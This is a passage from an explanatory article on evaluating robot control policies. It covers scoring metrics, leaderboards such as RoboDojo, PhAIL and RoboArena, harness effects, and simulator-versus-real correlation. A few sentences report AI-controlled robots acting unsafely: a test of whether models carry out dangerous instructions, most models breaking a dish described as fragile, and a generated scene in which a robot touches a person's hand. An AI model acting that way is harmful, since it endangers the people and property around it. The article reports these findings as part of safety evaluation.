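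Leaving out failed rollouts can keep them from distorting the comparison. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did this for two policies that put an energy bar on a tray, with 13 and 14 successes in 20 rollouts each. The second policy moved more smoothly in its successful rollouts. The failures were more informative. In those rollouts, the first policy mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it, while the second always picked it up but didn't put it on the tray. Leaving out failures can also bias the comparison, because if a policy succeeds only from easy starting positions, its smoothness is measured only from those. Comparing the policies from starting positions where both succeed avoids this.

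### The robot that never touched the bowl

The bowl task also shows how a motion score can go wrong when it ignores the task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues preferred that the robot not touch the table while pushing. They expressed this in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time:

*always (contact > 100 → z > 0.25)*

Whenever the contact sensor on the robot's hand reads more than 100, the hand's height *z* must be above 0.25. The sensor reads about 20 when the hand touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something.

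Software can check the rule and calculate a robustness score, which is positive if the rollout obeys the rule and grows with the margin by which it does. For an if–then rule, the score at each moment is either how far the "if" part is from being true or how far the "then" part is from being false, whichever is larger. If the rule must always hold, the rollout's score is the lowest score at any moment.

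A robot that pushes the bowl with its hand at 0.27 scores 0.27 − 0.25 = 0.02. A robot that never touches the bowl scores 100 − 20 = 80, because the "if" part is never true. The real scores clustered around 0 and 80. Of the six policies, the one that missed the bowl most often, nine times, had the most scores near 80. Kress-Gazit and colleagues read the two groups separately and took scores near 80 as a sign of missed bowls, but an evaluator who averaged all the scores would probably have ranked that policy first.

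Adding a second condition, *eventually (contact > 100)*, fixes this. The score for "eventually" is the highest value at any moment, and the score for two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their two scores. The table applies both conditions to three imaginary rollouts, with a contact reading of 500 during a push.

| Rollout | Height rule | Contact required | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the bowl | 80 | −80 | −80 |
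| Pushes with the hand at 0.27 | 0.02 | 400 | 0.02 |
| Pushes with the hand at 0.23 | −0.02 | 400 | −0.02 |

The robot that misses the bowl now comes last. However, a robot that taps the bowl once and retreats would still pass, so the evaluator must also require that the bowl eventually reaches the target area, which adds the success criterion to the rule. The sizes of the scores are still hard to interpret, because 80 is a sensor reading and 0.02 is a height. Averaging them makes no sense unless the evaluator first puts them on a common scale.

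### Speed and reliability on PhAIL

Speed is often part of the intended outcome. PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard that Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026, measures how fast real robot arms move items from one bin to another. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that the company chose units per hour and mean time between failures over success rate to match how businesses judge automation. According to Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL*, units per hour determine whether a robot on a fulfilment line pays for itself.

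*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four policies on wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, with about 35 rollouts for each policy on each object. The operators did not know which policy was running. A person controlling the same arm remotely provided the reference. The table leaves out SmolVLA, which was clearly the worst.

| Measure | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items placed within 30 seconds | 47% | 51% | 44% |
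| Average time per item, with failures counted as 240 seconds | 77.7 s | 77.2 s | 100.9 s |
| Speed relative to the person, averaged over object types | 13.8% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Chance of beating the person on a random item | 10.0% | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Rollouts with a safety stop | 4.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% |

Every policy comes first on at least one row. π0.5 and GR00T are statistically tied, so it means little that their order changes between rows. ACT places more items very quickly than either of them, but it also has more attempts that take a long time or fail. It would suit a buyer who cares more about avoiding safety stops than about throughput, but the safety-stop rates of 2.0% and 4.2% represent only about three rollouts in 151 and seven in 165. The rate also excludes items dropped outside the workspace, a failure that Arkhangelskiy associates especially with ACT.

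Mean time between failures favours slow robots. If two robots each fail on one item in 20, but one takes 10 seconds per item and the other takes 60, the first fails every 200 seconds and the second every 1,200. Arkhangelskiy found that a longer time limit also raises the time between failures, while lowering units per hour. Failures per hundred items would be a fairer measure of reliability. In its assessment of what robots can do, Epoch AI judges success rate and speed relative to a human separately.

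Timing data can also reveal differences that pass/fail results miss. For each policy, the evaluator plots the share of items placed within *t* seconds against *t*, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the two policies' curves. When Arkhangelskiy repeatedly drew samples from the PhAIL data, this test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 rollouts per object. Neither average time nor success within 30 or 60 seconds reached that detection rate with up to 30 rollouts. The benefit therefore came from comparing the whole curves, as average speed was almost no more sensitive than success rate. These detection rates may be optimistic, because resampling treats the gap observed in about 35 rollouts as the true one. The test also can't establish which policy is better when the curves cross.

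### Making the test harder

The other response to tied success rates is to keep success as the measure and change the task. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated table-top tasks, badly needs such a change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) lists six models with average success rates on LIBERO between 96.52% and 98.10%, and the results for the top two did not meet the paper's standard of evidence for a ranking. Yang, Dagli and colleagues criticize such benchmarks for testing policies in nearly the same scenes they trained on.

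Several groups have therefore made altered versions of LIBERO. LIBERO-Plus changes conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and the robot's starting pose. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one policy scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without further training. Its success rate was 94.92% under new lighting, but only 65.67% with new camera angles and 60.77% with new starting poses. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) alters the cameras and robot set-up at five levels of severity. Average success for eight models fell from 93.2% with no changes to 91.4% at the first level and 50.9% at the fifth. An evaluator can choose a level that brings success rates close to 50%.

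Harder versions can also be too hard. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares its own model with published results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro, another altered version of LIBERO. Both models had trained on the original.

| Change to the test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Different task | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
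| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |

π0.5 is near the ceiling on two changes and at the floor on another. The pattern suggests that it had partly memorised which movements to make. If so, its 95.8% with reworded instructions is less impressive than it looks, because a policy that ignores the instruction won't notice new wording either. Smoothness scores on the original LIBERO tasks would have been unlikely to expose this, since a memorised movement can be perfectly smooth.

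The reasoning model has the higher average over the four changes, 62.1% to 53.3%, but that lead depends on weighting the changes equally. A factory with fixed cameras and one product might not need to handle any of them. Harder tests also become less useful as policies improve. The best policy in the original RoboLab paper, from April 2026, succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts, and the leader on NVIDIA's page has reached 86.0%.

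When robots already do a fixed task well, measuring their speed is more useful than finding a harder task. On a real robot, Moon and colleagues' policy stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds, while the default policy took 6.02 seconds. Each succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, so someone who needs cups stacked repeatedly has a good reason to choose the faster policy.

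## Average scores on robot leaderboards

A leaderboard averages each policy's results over many tasks, and readers tend to take the policy with the highest average as the best at controlling robots in general. Whether the average supports that conclusion depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, how much each one counts, and what besides the policy affects the results.

### How RoboDojo calculates its score

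Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, introduced a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones, all for two-armed robots. The simulated tasks fall into five categories:

- generalization (12 tasks), where half the rollouts have unfamiliar objects, clutter, lighting and backgrounds
- precision (8 tasks), such as inserting tubes into narrow holes
- long-horizon (8 tasks), such as sorting several objects into the right places
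- memory (6 tasks), such as watching an object disappear on a conveyor and later picking out a matching one
- open (8 tasks), where the training data covers the necessary skills but not the instruction

The team trained 30 policies on its own simulated demonstrations and ran most of them 150 times on each task. It reports a success rate and a partial-credit score out of 100. For each measure, it averages the results within each of five task categories and then averages those five figures, which keeps the 12 generalization tasks from dominating. Each memory task therefore counts for 1/30 of the overall score, and each generalization task for 1/60.

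In the first results, from July 2026, a policy called Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA led with a score of 13.07 and a success rate of 8.80%. Spatial Forcing came second with 12.38 and 8.04%. If both policies had the full 150 rollouts per task, the gap between their success rates is about 1.5 standard errors, so their order could easily be due to chance. Expert human operators, who controlled the simulated robot through a virtual-reality system, scored 80.42 and succeeded 76.03% of the time.

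An average is a good summary of general ability if the policies that do well on one kind of task also do well on the others. In RoboDojo, the rank correlation between precision and memory scores is 0.89 across all 30 policies, but only 0.17 among the eight with the highest averages. Part of this drop is a selection effect, since a policy can reach the top eight by being strong in either category. Eight policies is also a small sample. The average separates capable policies from poor ones, but is a weak guide to which of the top policies is best at a particular kind of task.

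Averaging also hides differences within a category. On the generalization tasks, Hy-Embodied scored 21.98 in the standard scenes and 1.57 in the altered ones, so its category score of 11.77 is far from both. Spatial Forcing scored 21.25 and 6.98, nearly equal to Hy-Embodied in the standard scenes but over four times as high in the altered ones.

The physical part of RoboDojo has six tasks for each of three robot types, with ten rollouts per task. Three people score each rollout without knowing which policy is running. Human operators completed every task every time. Of the ten policies tested, π0.5 led with a score of 22.9 and a success rate of 12.8%. InternVLA-A1 came second with 12.0 and 7.2%, but all 13 of its successes were on three of the 18 tasks: stacking bowls, standing bottles upright and storing objects in a safe.

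### GPT-6 Astra's brief lead

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that can control a robot by specifying where its gripper should go. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra briefly had the highest score on RoboDojo, ahead of models built specifically for robots.

A follow-up article by Understanding Robots attributed Astra's lead to the benchmark's mix of tasks. Astra did very well on simulated tasks that need knowledge but only basic manipulation, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but it struggled with precise manipulation. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and RoboDojo had enough knowledge tasks to put Astra first. The article concluded that another model might have led if the benchmark had included even a couple more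 tasks that Astra was bad at.

RoboDojo's scoring rule makes that less likely. Because each category counts for a fifth of the total, two new precision tasks would change a policy's overall score only if its average on them differed from its average on the existing eight. In a plain average over tasks, however, two additions can be enough. The table shows the July scores of Hy-Embodied and Spatial Forcing recalculated under different rules, assuming each policy would score its current precision average on the added tasks.

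| What the average covers | Hy-Embodied | Spatial Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Five categories, equally weighted (official rule) | 13.07 | 12.38 |
| 42 tasks, equally weighted | 12.93 | 12.88 |
| 42 tasks and two more precision tasks | 12.97 | 13.08 |
| Four categories, without memory | 12.99 | 14.12 |

The two added tasks change the leader, but the margin is too small to mean much. Removing the memory category has a larger effect, because Hy-Embodied's official lead depends on its memory score of 13.37 against 5.43. Someone whose robot won't need memory could reasonably exclude that category and prefer Spatial Forcing.

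RoboDojo has since listed agent-based systems such as Astra separately from models trained to produce robot actions. This avoids comparing very different systems but doesn't settle how much each task should count. Astra also stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, a delay that neither partial credit nor success rate measures directly.

### The same model with different control software

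A language model controls a robot through software that determines which commands it can give and how often. Robocurve, a company that independently tests AI models on real robots, found that this software can matter a great deal.

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes an experiment in which Robocurve had Astra use physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another AI response each time. With these tools, the same model succeeded in all ten attempts. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of AI processing fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt.

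Ten attempts per version is a small sample, but if the controls made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Robocurve allowed the same number of model calls in both versions, but the new tools let Astra do more with each call, so the conditions weren't equal.

CaP-Agent0, a simulated system that controls robots by writing code, shows a similar dependence. *Robotics Harness Optimization* reports that the system's success rate falls from 68.29% to 24% when it cannot revise its code during a rollout. Anthropic tested several ways of connecting language models to robots and found that the models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to coordinate the joints.

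Hardware affects the score too. In another Robocurve test, which examined whether models would carry out dangerous instructions, 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Tom's Hardware reports that Robocurve counted 22 of these as failed attempts by the model. Leaving out the overheated trials raises Astra's completion rate from 61.9% to 64.5% but doesn't change the ranking of the three models tested.

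These scores therefore describe the whole system of model, control software and robot. That is the right thing to measure for a buyer, who will use all three together, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure progress in the models alone. Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that success at placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. That increase is strong evidence of a better model only if both used the same control software.

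Giving every model the same controls removes one difference between them, but those controls may suit one model better than another. An evaluator could instead let each developer tune the controls and then compare the best systems. Rerunning the older model with the newer software would show how much of an improvement came from the software.

### Artificial Analysis's humanoid benchmark

On 25 November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, a benchmark in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot by writing and running code. A separate controller keeps the robot balanced. According to Laurente-Ticong, nine models attempted ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself, and was then tested with new room layouts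 and lighting.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a mean score of 71.0 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5. The score includes partial credit. Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, so if a completed attempt earns 100 points, the 39 incomplete ones averaged about 26.

Astra also got full marks on four tasks: playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. If every task had ten attempts and equal weight, as the totals suggest, these four tasks account for 40 of its 71 points. It completed 21 of 60 attempts on the other six. None of the nine models put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack.

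Someone who wants help with housework would learn more from the laundry and dishwasher results than from the average. The warehouse task didn't help rank the models, because all nine got full marks on it. Because the tasks were weighted equally, it added ten points to each model's score, over a third of the last-place model's 29.1.

Some of the successes are also narrower than the task names suggest. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. This counts as moving a box, but it is poor evidence that the robot could pick up a mug. In a separate experiment, which the benchmark score does not include, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although their instructions described it as fragile.

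### Rankings from pairwise comparisons

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to choose their own tasks and scenes rather than follow a fixed list, all using the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server assigns two policies without revealing their names. The evaluator writes an instruction, runs both policies from closely matched starting positions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and says which one they prefer and why.

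A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))*

This is the Rasch formula with a second policy in place of the task. Software finds the strengths that make the observed preferences most probable, so it can rank policies that were never compared directly. For example, if evaluators prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons and B to C in 75%, the model predicts that they would prefer A to C in 90%.

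The formula ignores the task, although a policy may be good at opening drawers and bad at pouring. Atreya and colleagues therefore added task types:

*P(A preferred to B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θA + ψA,t − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θB + ψB,t − τₜ)]*

Here σ is the logistic function, *ν* is the share of comparisons that belong to task type *t*, *τ* is that type's difficulty, and *ψ* is a policy's particular strength or weakness on it. Each term is the probability that A does well and B does badly on that type, multiplied by the type's share. Floor and ceiling effects still apply, because this probability is small when a task is very hard or very easy for both policies. The software estimates all these quantities from the preferences, so nobody has to label the tasks. The analyst chooses only the number of types.

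Atreya and colleagues tested the method by having evaluators run all seven policies on every task, for 4,284 rollouts in total, and ranking the policies by average progress. Rankings from 612 pairwise comparisons matched this reference ranking better than those from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

This test favours RoboArena to some extent, because the reference ranking uses tasks that RoboArena's evaluators chose and includes the rollouts from the pairwise comparisons. The conventional evaluation used different tasks. The test is good evidence that a few comparisons can recover the ranking that a much larger set of rollouts produces on similar tasks. It doesn't show that those tasks represent what robots will do outside university laboratories.

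Preferences can also depend on things other than success. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. Atreya and colleagues see this as useful extra information and recommend reporting both progress and preference rankings. But the preference label is binary, so a preference between two failures counts as much as one between a success and a failure.

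Ranking policies by evaluators' pairwise preferences can put the less successful policy first when most rollouts fail. Suppose policy A succeeds in 30% of rollouts and policy B in 20%, independently. Only A succeeds in 24% of comparisons and only B in 14%. The other 62% are ties, in which both succeed or both fail. If evaluators always prefer a success to a failure, but prefer B's faster motion in 60% of the ties, B wins 51% of all comparisons. Progress scores could reveal the problem if the evaluators scored both policies consistently.

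RoboArena also relies on volunteers, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that teams often didn't finish the comparisons assigned to them. RoboArena's leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons. One of the marked policies, from the Chinese company Spirit, was competing for first place when the article appeared. On RoboDojo, the company's Spirit v1.5 came 28th of 30 in simulation and ninth of ten in the physical trials.

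The small number of comparisons may explain some of this difference. The two leaderboards also use different robots and tasks, and may have tested different versions. RoboArena runs policies as their developers submit them, whereas RoboDojo's team trained the policies itself, so a poor result on RoboDojo could reflect the training as well as the underlying model.

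## Simulated trials in place of physical ones

The RoboDojo team ran most policies 150 times on each simulated task but only ten times on each physical one. A simulated rollout needs no robot and nobody to put the objects back, and many can run at the same time. For the simulated tasks, however, the policies had learned from simulated demonstrations. When a policy has learned from real demonstrations and will control a real robot, its simulated score is useful only as a prediction of its real-world score.

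Evaluators can make that prediction with a physics simulator or a video model. A physics simulator calculates how the robot and the objects move, then renders images of the result. A video model directly generates the images that the robot's cameras would record next, without calculating the motion first.

### A trial in a physics simulator

In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, an early attempt to use simulated copies of real scenes to test policies trained on real data. They tuned the simulated arm until it responded to commands as the real one did, a procedure called system identification. They also edited the images to look more like the real camera's, for example by putting a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects. This takes a lot of skilled work. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*,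 estimates that closing the visual gap between simulated and real images can take months.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated much of the work. It starts from one video of the scene and estimates the distance to each surface. It cuts out one object, fills in the gap behind it and repeats this until no objects are left. It then generates a three-dimensional shape for each object and puts it in the right place. The mass and friction are educated guesses from a model that processes images and text.

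Once the scene exists, a trial runs much as it does in Toyota's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*:

1. A random seed determines the starting arrangement. Every policy gets the same seeds, so all of them face the same scenes.
2. The simulator renders the camera images, and the policy returns commands for the robot.
3. The simulator calculates the resulting movements and contacts and renders new images, which go back to the policy.
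4. Software checks yes/no conditions, such as whether the mug is upright. The trial ends after a fixed time.

The simulator stores the position of every object, so nobody has to judge whether, for example, a mug is upright. Its weakness is the simulated physics, particularly for cloth, liquids and other materials that change shape.

### A trial in a video model

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on recordings of real robot arms. Each simulated trial begins with images from three cameras, taken at the start of a physical rollout. The policy receives these images and the instruction, and returns speeds for the robot's joints. Software calculates where those speeds would take the gripper. The video model uses the gripper's path and the earlier images to generate the next four frames, about a quarter of a second of video. The policy then receives the newest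 frame and returns the next joint speeds, and the cycle continues for 30 seconds.

The evaluation is closed-loop, as in a physics simulator. Only the policy receives the instruction, so the video model can't show a completed task just because the instruction describes one.

A video model needs no three-dimensional shapes or friction values, so a towel takes no more work to set up than a wooden block. But nothing forces the generated images to obey physics. In one of the Gemini team's videos, a new object spontaneously appears while the gripper is handling another. The model also doesn't output object positions that could be used to check the result, so a person or an automated judge must score the video.

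Errors can also accumulate, since the model generates each frame from its own earlier frames. The Gemini team's trials last only eight seconds, whereas Toyota's apple-slicing task can take three minutes. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) report in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* a video model that stays stable for more than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Stability means that the images remain coherent, which is a lower standard than showing what would really have happened.

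### Measuring the cost of a wrong ranking

Neither Pearson's correlation nor rank correlation shows how much real performance an evaluator would lose by trusting the simulated ranking. Li and colleagues proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, for this purpose. For each policy, the evaluator finds all the pairs that the simulated scores put in the wrong order, takes the largest real performance gap among them, and then averages these gaps over the policies:

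*MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[(Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)]*

*R* is a policy's real success rate, *S* is its simulated success rate, and the last factor is 1 if *R* and *S* order the policies differently and 0 otherwise. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Largest gap in a wrongly ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
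| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

In this example, only A and B are in the wrong order, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.13. Pearson's correlation is 0.87, which most people would call strong. Yet an evaluator who chose the policy with the highest simulated score would pick B, whose real success rate is 20 percentage points lower than A's.

If A's real success rate were 0.61, the same mistake would count for one point and the MMRV would be below 0.01. That is sensible, but it means a low MMRV doesn't always indicate a good simulator. When all the policies' real success rates are within five points of each other, the MMRV can't exceed 0.05 even if the simulator reverses their order.

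### The Veo study

The Gemini team fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 on robot recordings and used it to compare eight variants of one policy for a two-armed robot. The team tested them on 80 combinations of a starting scene and an instruction, from five tasks such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. People scored each generated video as a success or a failure.

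The video scores ranked the eight variants accurately and correlated strongly with the real success rates, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The real rates were also uncertain. If the team ran each combination once per variant, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points.

The team then used an image-editing model to add objects to the starting scenes, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the videos correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Pearson's correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but over only a handful of conditions. When the team compared five policies on the unfamiliar objects, all of them did so badly that they were hard to tell apart. The predicted rates were again too low.

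Video models can also help find dangerous behaviour, even when their predicted success rates are inaccurate. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team repeated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. If a generated hazard is false, the evaluator has wasted one physical check. A set of videos without hazards is only weak evidence that the robot is safe, because the video model may fail to generate an accident that would happen in reality.

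### RoboWorld and the RoboArena leaderboard

Jeon and colleagues tested their video model against RoboArena, the leaderboard that relies on volunteers' physical comparisons. They generated trials for eight of its policies, starting from the first images of the physical trials. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970. The 4,186 generated trials took about 100 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 86 seconds each.

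The language model GPT-4o scored the videos, so the result depends on its scoring as well as on the video model. It gave each video 0 to 5 points for progress, using a rubric that allows for errors in the video. If an error appears just as the robot touches the right object, the policy gets 3 points, one more than for coming near the object without touching it. This avoids penalizing the policy for the video model's mistake, but nobody knows whether the policy would have succeeded.

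| Scoring method | Pearson's correlation with RoboArena |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0–5 points | 0.989 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0–5 points | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o, success or failure | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, success or failure | 0.876 |

All four correlations are high. The method that Jeon and colleagues chose has the highest, but they compared the methods on the same eight policies. Testing the methods on a new set of policies would be fairer.

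Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like extreme environments, including a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. Scores from these trials still had a correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, and they suggest that the method could test policies before deployment in such places. The correlation doesn't support this, because RoboArena's physical trials took place in ordinary surroundings. It shows only that the policies kept roughly the same order when the background changed, which would also happen if the video model left out everything special about a spacecraft.

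### When the video is too kind

The Gemini team's video model underrated its policies, but video models can also overrate policies. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) compared real and generated trials of six policies for a surgical robot. The four tasks were picking up a needle, passing it between grippers, pushing it through a practice pad and tying a knot. Success rates were on average 14 percentage points higher in the generated videos than in the real trials. In some videos, the needle snapped into a gripper that wasn't lined up with it.

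This is partly due to the training recordings. A version of the video model trained without recordings of failures overrated the policies by 32.5 points, presumably because its training data included few missed grasps. The problem was much less visible in the correlation with real results, which averaged 0.71 across the tasks for the full model and 0.62 for the version trained without failures.

### What makes simulated and real results agree

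*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three physics simulators using the same five policies and nine table-top tasks, with 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones. The study changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object to be handled, and calculated the agreement between simulated and real results separately for each kind of change. The table shows each simulator's average. SIMPLER's average covers only three kinds of change because it had no test with unfamiliar objects.

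| Simulator | Rank correlation | Pearson's correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.015 |

The averages hide large differences. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the appearance changed. With only five policies, a random order reaches a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so any single correlation is weak evidence. Each real success rate also comes from only 45 rollouts. The study warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

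Its more useful suggestion is to check whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. For each policy, the study measured how much harm each change did, on a scale from 0 for the least damaging change to 1 for the most damaging:

*sensitivity = (highest success rate − success rate under this change) / (highest − lowest success rate)*

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by new layouts, new wording and new appearance. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts reduced performance the most and unfamiliar objects had a much smaller effect, so a developer who relied on it might have worked on the wrong problem. The study also reports that simulators with more realistic failures ranked policies more accurately. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only three simulators.

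Fine-tuning the policies on a few demonstrations from the simulator improved the agreement further. A policy trained on real images may fail in a simulator only because the images look slightly different, and a little fine-tuning corrects for this. Fine-tuning did not always raise success rates, and some policies got worse at stacking a cube. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with none, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. The study found the best number by comparing each version with the real results for the same five policies, so the improvement may be smaller for others.

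Better simulated copies of a scene may reduce the need to fine-tune policies in the simulator. Ranawaka and colleagues report an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 across seven tasks and five types of policy, without such fine-tuning. PolaRiS, an earlier system for building simulated copies of real scenes, had a correlation more than 0.59 lower under the same conditions.

### Why a high correlation does not make physical trials unnecessary

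RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 comes from eight policies. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 to nearly 1, and even 0.94 would be high. A bigger problem is that the correlation depends on how much the policies differ as well as on the simulator's accuracy.

Suppose a simulated score equals the real success rate plus a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of *s* points, the expected correlation is about

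*r = s / √(s² + 5²)*

The same simulator has a correlation of 0.99 for a mixed group of good and bad policies with *s* = 30, but only 0.51 for a group of similar versions with *s* = 3. If its errors are independent and normally distributed, it almost always ranks two policies correctly when they are 30 points apart, but only about 66% of the time when they are three points apart. Developers comparing versions of one policy are usually dealing with small differences like the latter.

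The Veo study is closer to that situation because its eight policies were variants of one model, but it is weak evidence about other designs, since the simulator's error may depend on how a policy behaves. Zbinden and colleagues attribute the impossible needle movements in their simulations to gaps in the training recordings, and a policy that pushes objects instead of grasping them, as earlier policies did, would probably encounter more of these gaps. Similarly, a wrong friction value in a physics simulator may hardly matter when a robot grips an object firmly, but it could decide whether a push succeeds.

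Simulation is still very useful for finding faults and ruling out clearly bad policies. The evidence doesn't support using it alone to choose between policies that perform similarly, approve a new kind of policy, or report a success rate.

### Toyota's mug and the time limit

Simulated and real results sometimes differ because the two tests have different rules. When the Toyota team tested policies on turning a mug the right way up, every policy succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation. The team had expected policies to do better in simulation, where conditions are more predictable.

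One likely cause was the time limit. The simulator stopped each rollout after a fixed time, even if the robot was about to finish. On the real robot, the operator let the policy continue until it succeeded, did something dangerous or stopped making progress, so it had time to fail and try again. When the team recounted the real rollouts using the simulator's time limit, the success rate was similarly low. More realistic images or physics would not have fixed this difference.

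A short time limit can also change the ranking of policies. If one policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts but takes 40 seconds, and another succeeds in 60% but takes 20, a 30-second limit gives the better policy a score of zero. Evaluators can avoid this by using the same limit in simulated and physical trials, or by recording when each success occurs and calculating the success rate for any limit.

The team found the same surprising pattern when the robot had to put a kiwi in the centre of the table. The robot behaved differently in simulation than in reality on this task, and the team hasn't explained why.

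### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

If an evaluator knows how far the simulated scores are from the real ones, they can correct for it. They run a large number of simulated trials, then run a smaller set of scenes both in simulation and on the real robot:

*corrected score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials*

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 2,000 simulated trials. On 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 29 times in reality, a difference of −14 percentage points. Adding that difference to the simulated 70% gives a corrected success rate of 56%.

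Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots in a system called SureSim, which calculates bounds on a policy's average real performance over a range of scenes. The corrected score is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the paired scenes are a random sample of the large simulated set. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator chooses scenes because they are easy to set up.

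Removing the bias doesn't necessarily save physical trials. With *N* simulated trials and *n* separate pairs, the variance of the corrected score is

*Var(simulated)/N + Var(real − simulated)/n*

while *n* real trials alone have a variance of Var(real)/*n*. The first term almost disappears when *N* is large. The correction therefore saves trials only if the differences between paired results vary less than the real results do. In the example, suppose the paired results disagreed on 11 of the 50 scenes. The corrected score would have a standard error of 6.4 points, compared with 7.0 for the real trials alone. All that simulation would have done the work of about nine extra physical trials.

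The method is safer if the simulated scores in both the large set and the pairs are multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, because a poor simulator then affects the result less. The table shows how many paired trials give the same precision as 100 real trials alone. It assumes a success rate of 50% in both settings, unlimited simulated trials and the best possible weight.

| Scenes with the same result in both settings | Pairs needed, plain correction | Pairs needed, weighted correction |
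|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 | 96 |
| 75% | 100 | 75 |
| 90% | 40 | 36 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 |

The plain correction saves physical trials only if the simulator agrees with the physical result on more than three-quarters of the scenes. At 60% agreement, it is worse than ignoring the simulator. The correlations reported for Veo and RoboWorld don't show whether a simulator meets this standard, because they compare averages across policies, while the saving depends on predicting which individual trials of one policy will fail.

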